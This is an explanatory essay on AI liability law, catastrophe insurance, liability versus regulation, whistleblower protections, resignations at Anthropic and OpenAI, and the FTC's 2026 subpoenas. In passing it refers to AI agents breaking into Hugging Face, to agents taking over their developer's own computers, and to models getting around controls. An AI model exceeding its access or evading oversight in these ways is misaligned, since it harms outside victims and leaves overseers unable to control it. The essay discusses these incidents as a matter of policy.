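A leading developer could pay the damages that courts might award for the deaths and injuries in these suits. Twenty cases at $6 million each would cost $120 million. But if an AI system shut down a country's power grid for a month, the damage could exceed everything the developer owned, and nobody could collect damages for human extinction. Even a rich developer would therefore be judgment-proof for the worst outcomes, as some asbestos makers were.

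In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money.

Suppose a developer's way of running agents has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer can pay at most $100 billion, its expected liability is only $100 million a year, which leaves $900 million of expected harm that it can ignore. Suppose the same way of running agents also has a one in ten chance each year of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $9 billion for each near miss would add $900 million to the developer's expected annual costs and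 close the gap.

American law makes such an award difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the July break-in cost Hugging Face $15 million, punitive damages would normally stop at $135 million, or 1.5% of the $9 billion in the example. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, on which experts disagree enormously. And when agents take over only their own developer's computers, there may be no outside victim who could sue.

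### When insurers reduce risk

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance. If a developer had to insure against damages larger than it could pay itself, an insurer with money at stake would have to judge the danger in advance. The insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them.

Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' pressure on firms to be safer outweighs this effect. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, inspected clients and paid for safety research. At other times they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply only on paper and hide information.

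Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where a firm's own incentives are weakest. A company may lose sales if its product injures customers, so it has some reason to protect them. It has less reason to protect strangers, especially from a rare disaster that its managers find hard to imagine. By this reasoning, insurers could do more to prevent an AI agent from attacking a power grid than to make a chatbot safer for its users.

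Trout does not expect the market to provide such insurance on its own, and proposes a law requiring a few large developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout would prefer that the developers jointly own the insurer, as nuclear operators do. The law would bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research but could benefit from Trout's recommendations.

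The amount of insurance cover matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a large developer spent $2 billion a year on monitoring its agents. Suppose this monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a full payout from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

| Insurance cover | Fall in the insurer's expected costs | Does a matching discount pay for monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $12 million a year | no |
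| $50 billion | $2 billion a year | just |

The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. A policy of that size would hardly affect a large developer's safety spending. But cover of $50 billion would be about three times what the American nuclear industry's scheme provides. Under that scheme, every reactor operator must contribute if one plant's accident exhausts its own insurance, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the 1957 law behind the scheme caps operators' liability at the insurance available. Victims can expect to be paid quickly up to the cap, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident could cause.

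### Liability instead of regulation, or both

In a 2024 article for *Lawfare*, Weil argued that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance because regulators do not know which precautions work. A developer that must pay for any harm has a reason to find out, and to do more than the rules require. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed protecting developers from many lawsuits if private standards bodies certified them, while uncertified developers would remain exposed to those suits.

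In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when firms know more than regulators about the danger, and regulation works better when firms could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. All these conditions apply to frontier AI, because developers know their models best but could not pay for a catastrophe, and outsiders may never learn of a near miss. This is a strong argument for using both, with courts handling injuries to users and binding rules covering disasters that nobody could compensate for.

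Using both can also make each more effective. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already have some legal force, because American courts consult them when deciding whether a company was negligent. Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs lacked one. Similarly, a developer that ran no monitors on its agents could not excuse itself just by showing that its rivals ran none either. This gives a developer that does run monitors some protection against being undercut, since a careless rival would face the same liability, at least if both could pay damages.

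A rule can also weaken liability, as the one requiring warnings on cigarette packets did. An AI company might argue that passing a government test showed it had been careful, unless the law barred that argument.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on whistleblowers

Whether lawsuits and rules work depends partly on what people inside the companies can reveal. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth.

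After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, but the threat may have kept people quiet for years. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet illegal.

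California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Since January 2026 it has barred developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who noticed such a danger while doing other work might not qualify. It covers reports to officials or managers, but not to journalists.

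Since August 2026, European law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. In the United States, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide, including contractors.

### The departures of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

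By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier developers.

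It is hard to show that either resignation changed a developer's practices. OpenAI introduced new safety measures that autumn, but it had already begun rewriting its rules in August. The FTC's inquiry into both companies had already begun in the summer, so the resignations did not start it.

As reported, both warnings were judgements about how the companies behave, not the kind of court evidence that the tobacco insiders Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand provided. Robinson could probably have testified about how OpenAI drafted its safety reports and what it left out. Bengio's advice also has a drawback here, since people who leave can no longer see what the company does next.

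### What outsiders still do not know

Unlike the cigarette companies, AI developers already admit the general danger, so another insider's warning about extinction adds little to what the public knows. Insiders could add much more by disclosing facts about particular decisions.

| What remains largely hidden | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| how long the safety tests on each model lasted, and who shortened them | it would show whether managers were reacting to a rival's release |
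| how often models have got around controls without harming an outsider | these near misses have no victim to sue |
| which safety recommendations executives rejected | OpenAI's framework allows its leaders to do this |
| how much AI is speeding up each company's own research | a limit on that speed would be meaningless without it |

A company that publicly admits the general danger can seem to have nothing to hide, which can make the details harder to obtain. OpenAI warned about dangerous AI for years, but outsiders learned only after the Hugging Face break-in that one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in May.

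There are also good reasons to limit public disclosure, because an employee who published the details of a security flaw, or of a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, could help an attacker. Reporting to a regulator with technical staff avoids that risk, but it is only useful if the regulator can act on what it learns.

### What the FTC's demands might bring out

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that people at other AI companies had received similar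 demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its lawyers could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote about the same model. A company that advertised careful testing while its engineers complained of having no time to test would be vulnerable to a deception claim. It would be harder to accuse a company of deception if it had warned the public about the problems its staff described, although the FTC could still argue that releasing the model was unfair.

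The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose other serious remedies. Jones describes orders that made the photo app company Everalbum and the diet company WW International destroy models built with improperly used personal data. Losing a frontier model would cost a developer far more than the maximum penalties under California's or New York's law. But those orders concerned the data used to build the models, so they are only a loose precedent for a case about safety.

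The public may not see much of the evidence. The FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings a case, and a settlement could leave most of the documents in its files. Florida's suit could reveal more if it reaches trial, as Minnesota's suit against the cigarette companies did.

The most useful documents would be those in which managers explained why they released a model or skipped a safeguard, because these would help show whether the reason was competition or simply profit.
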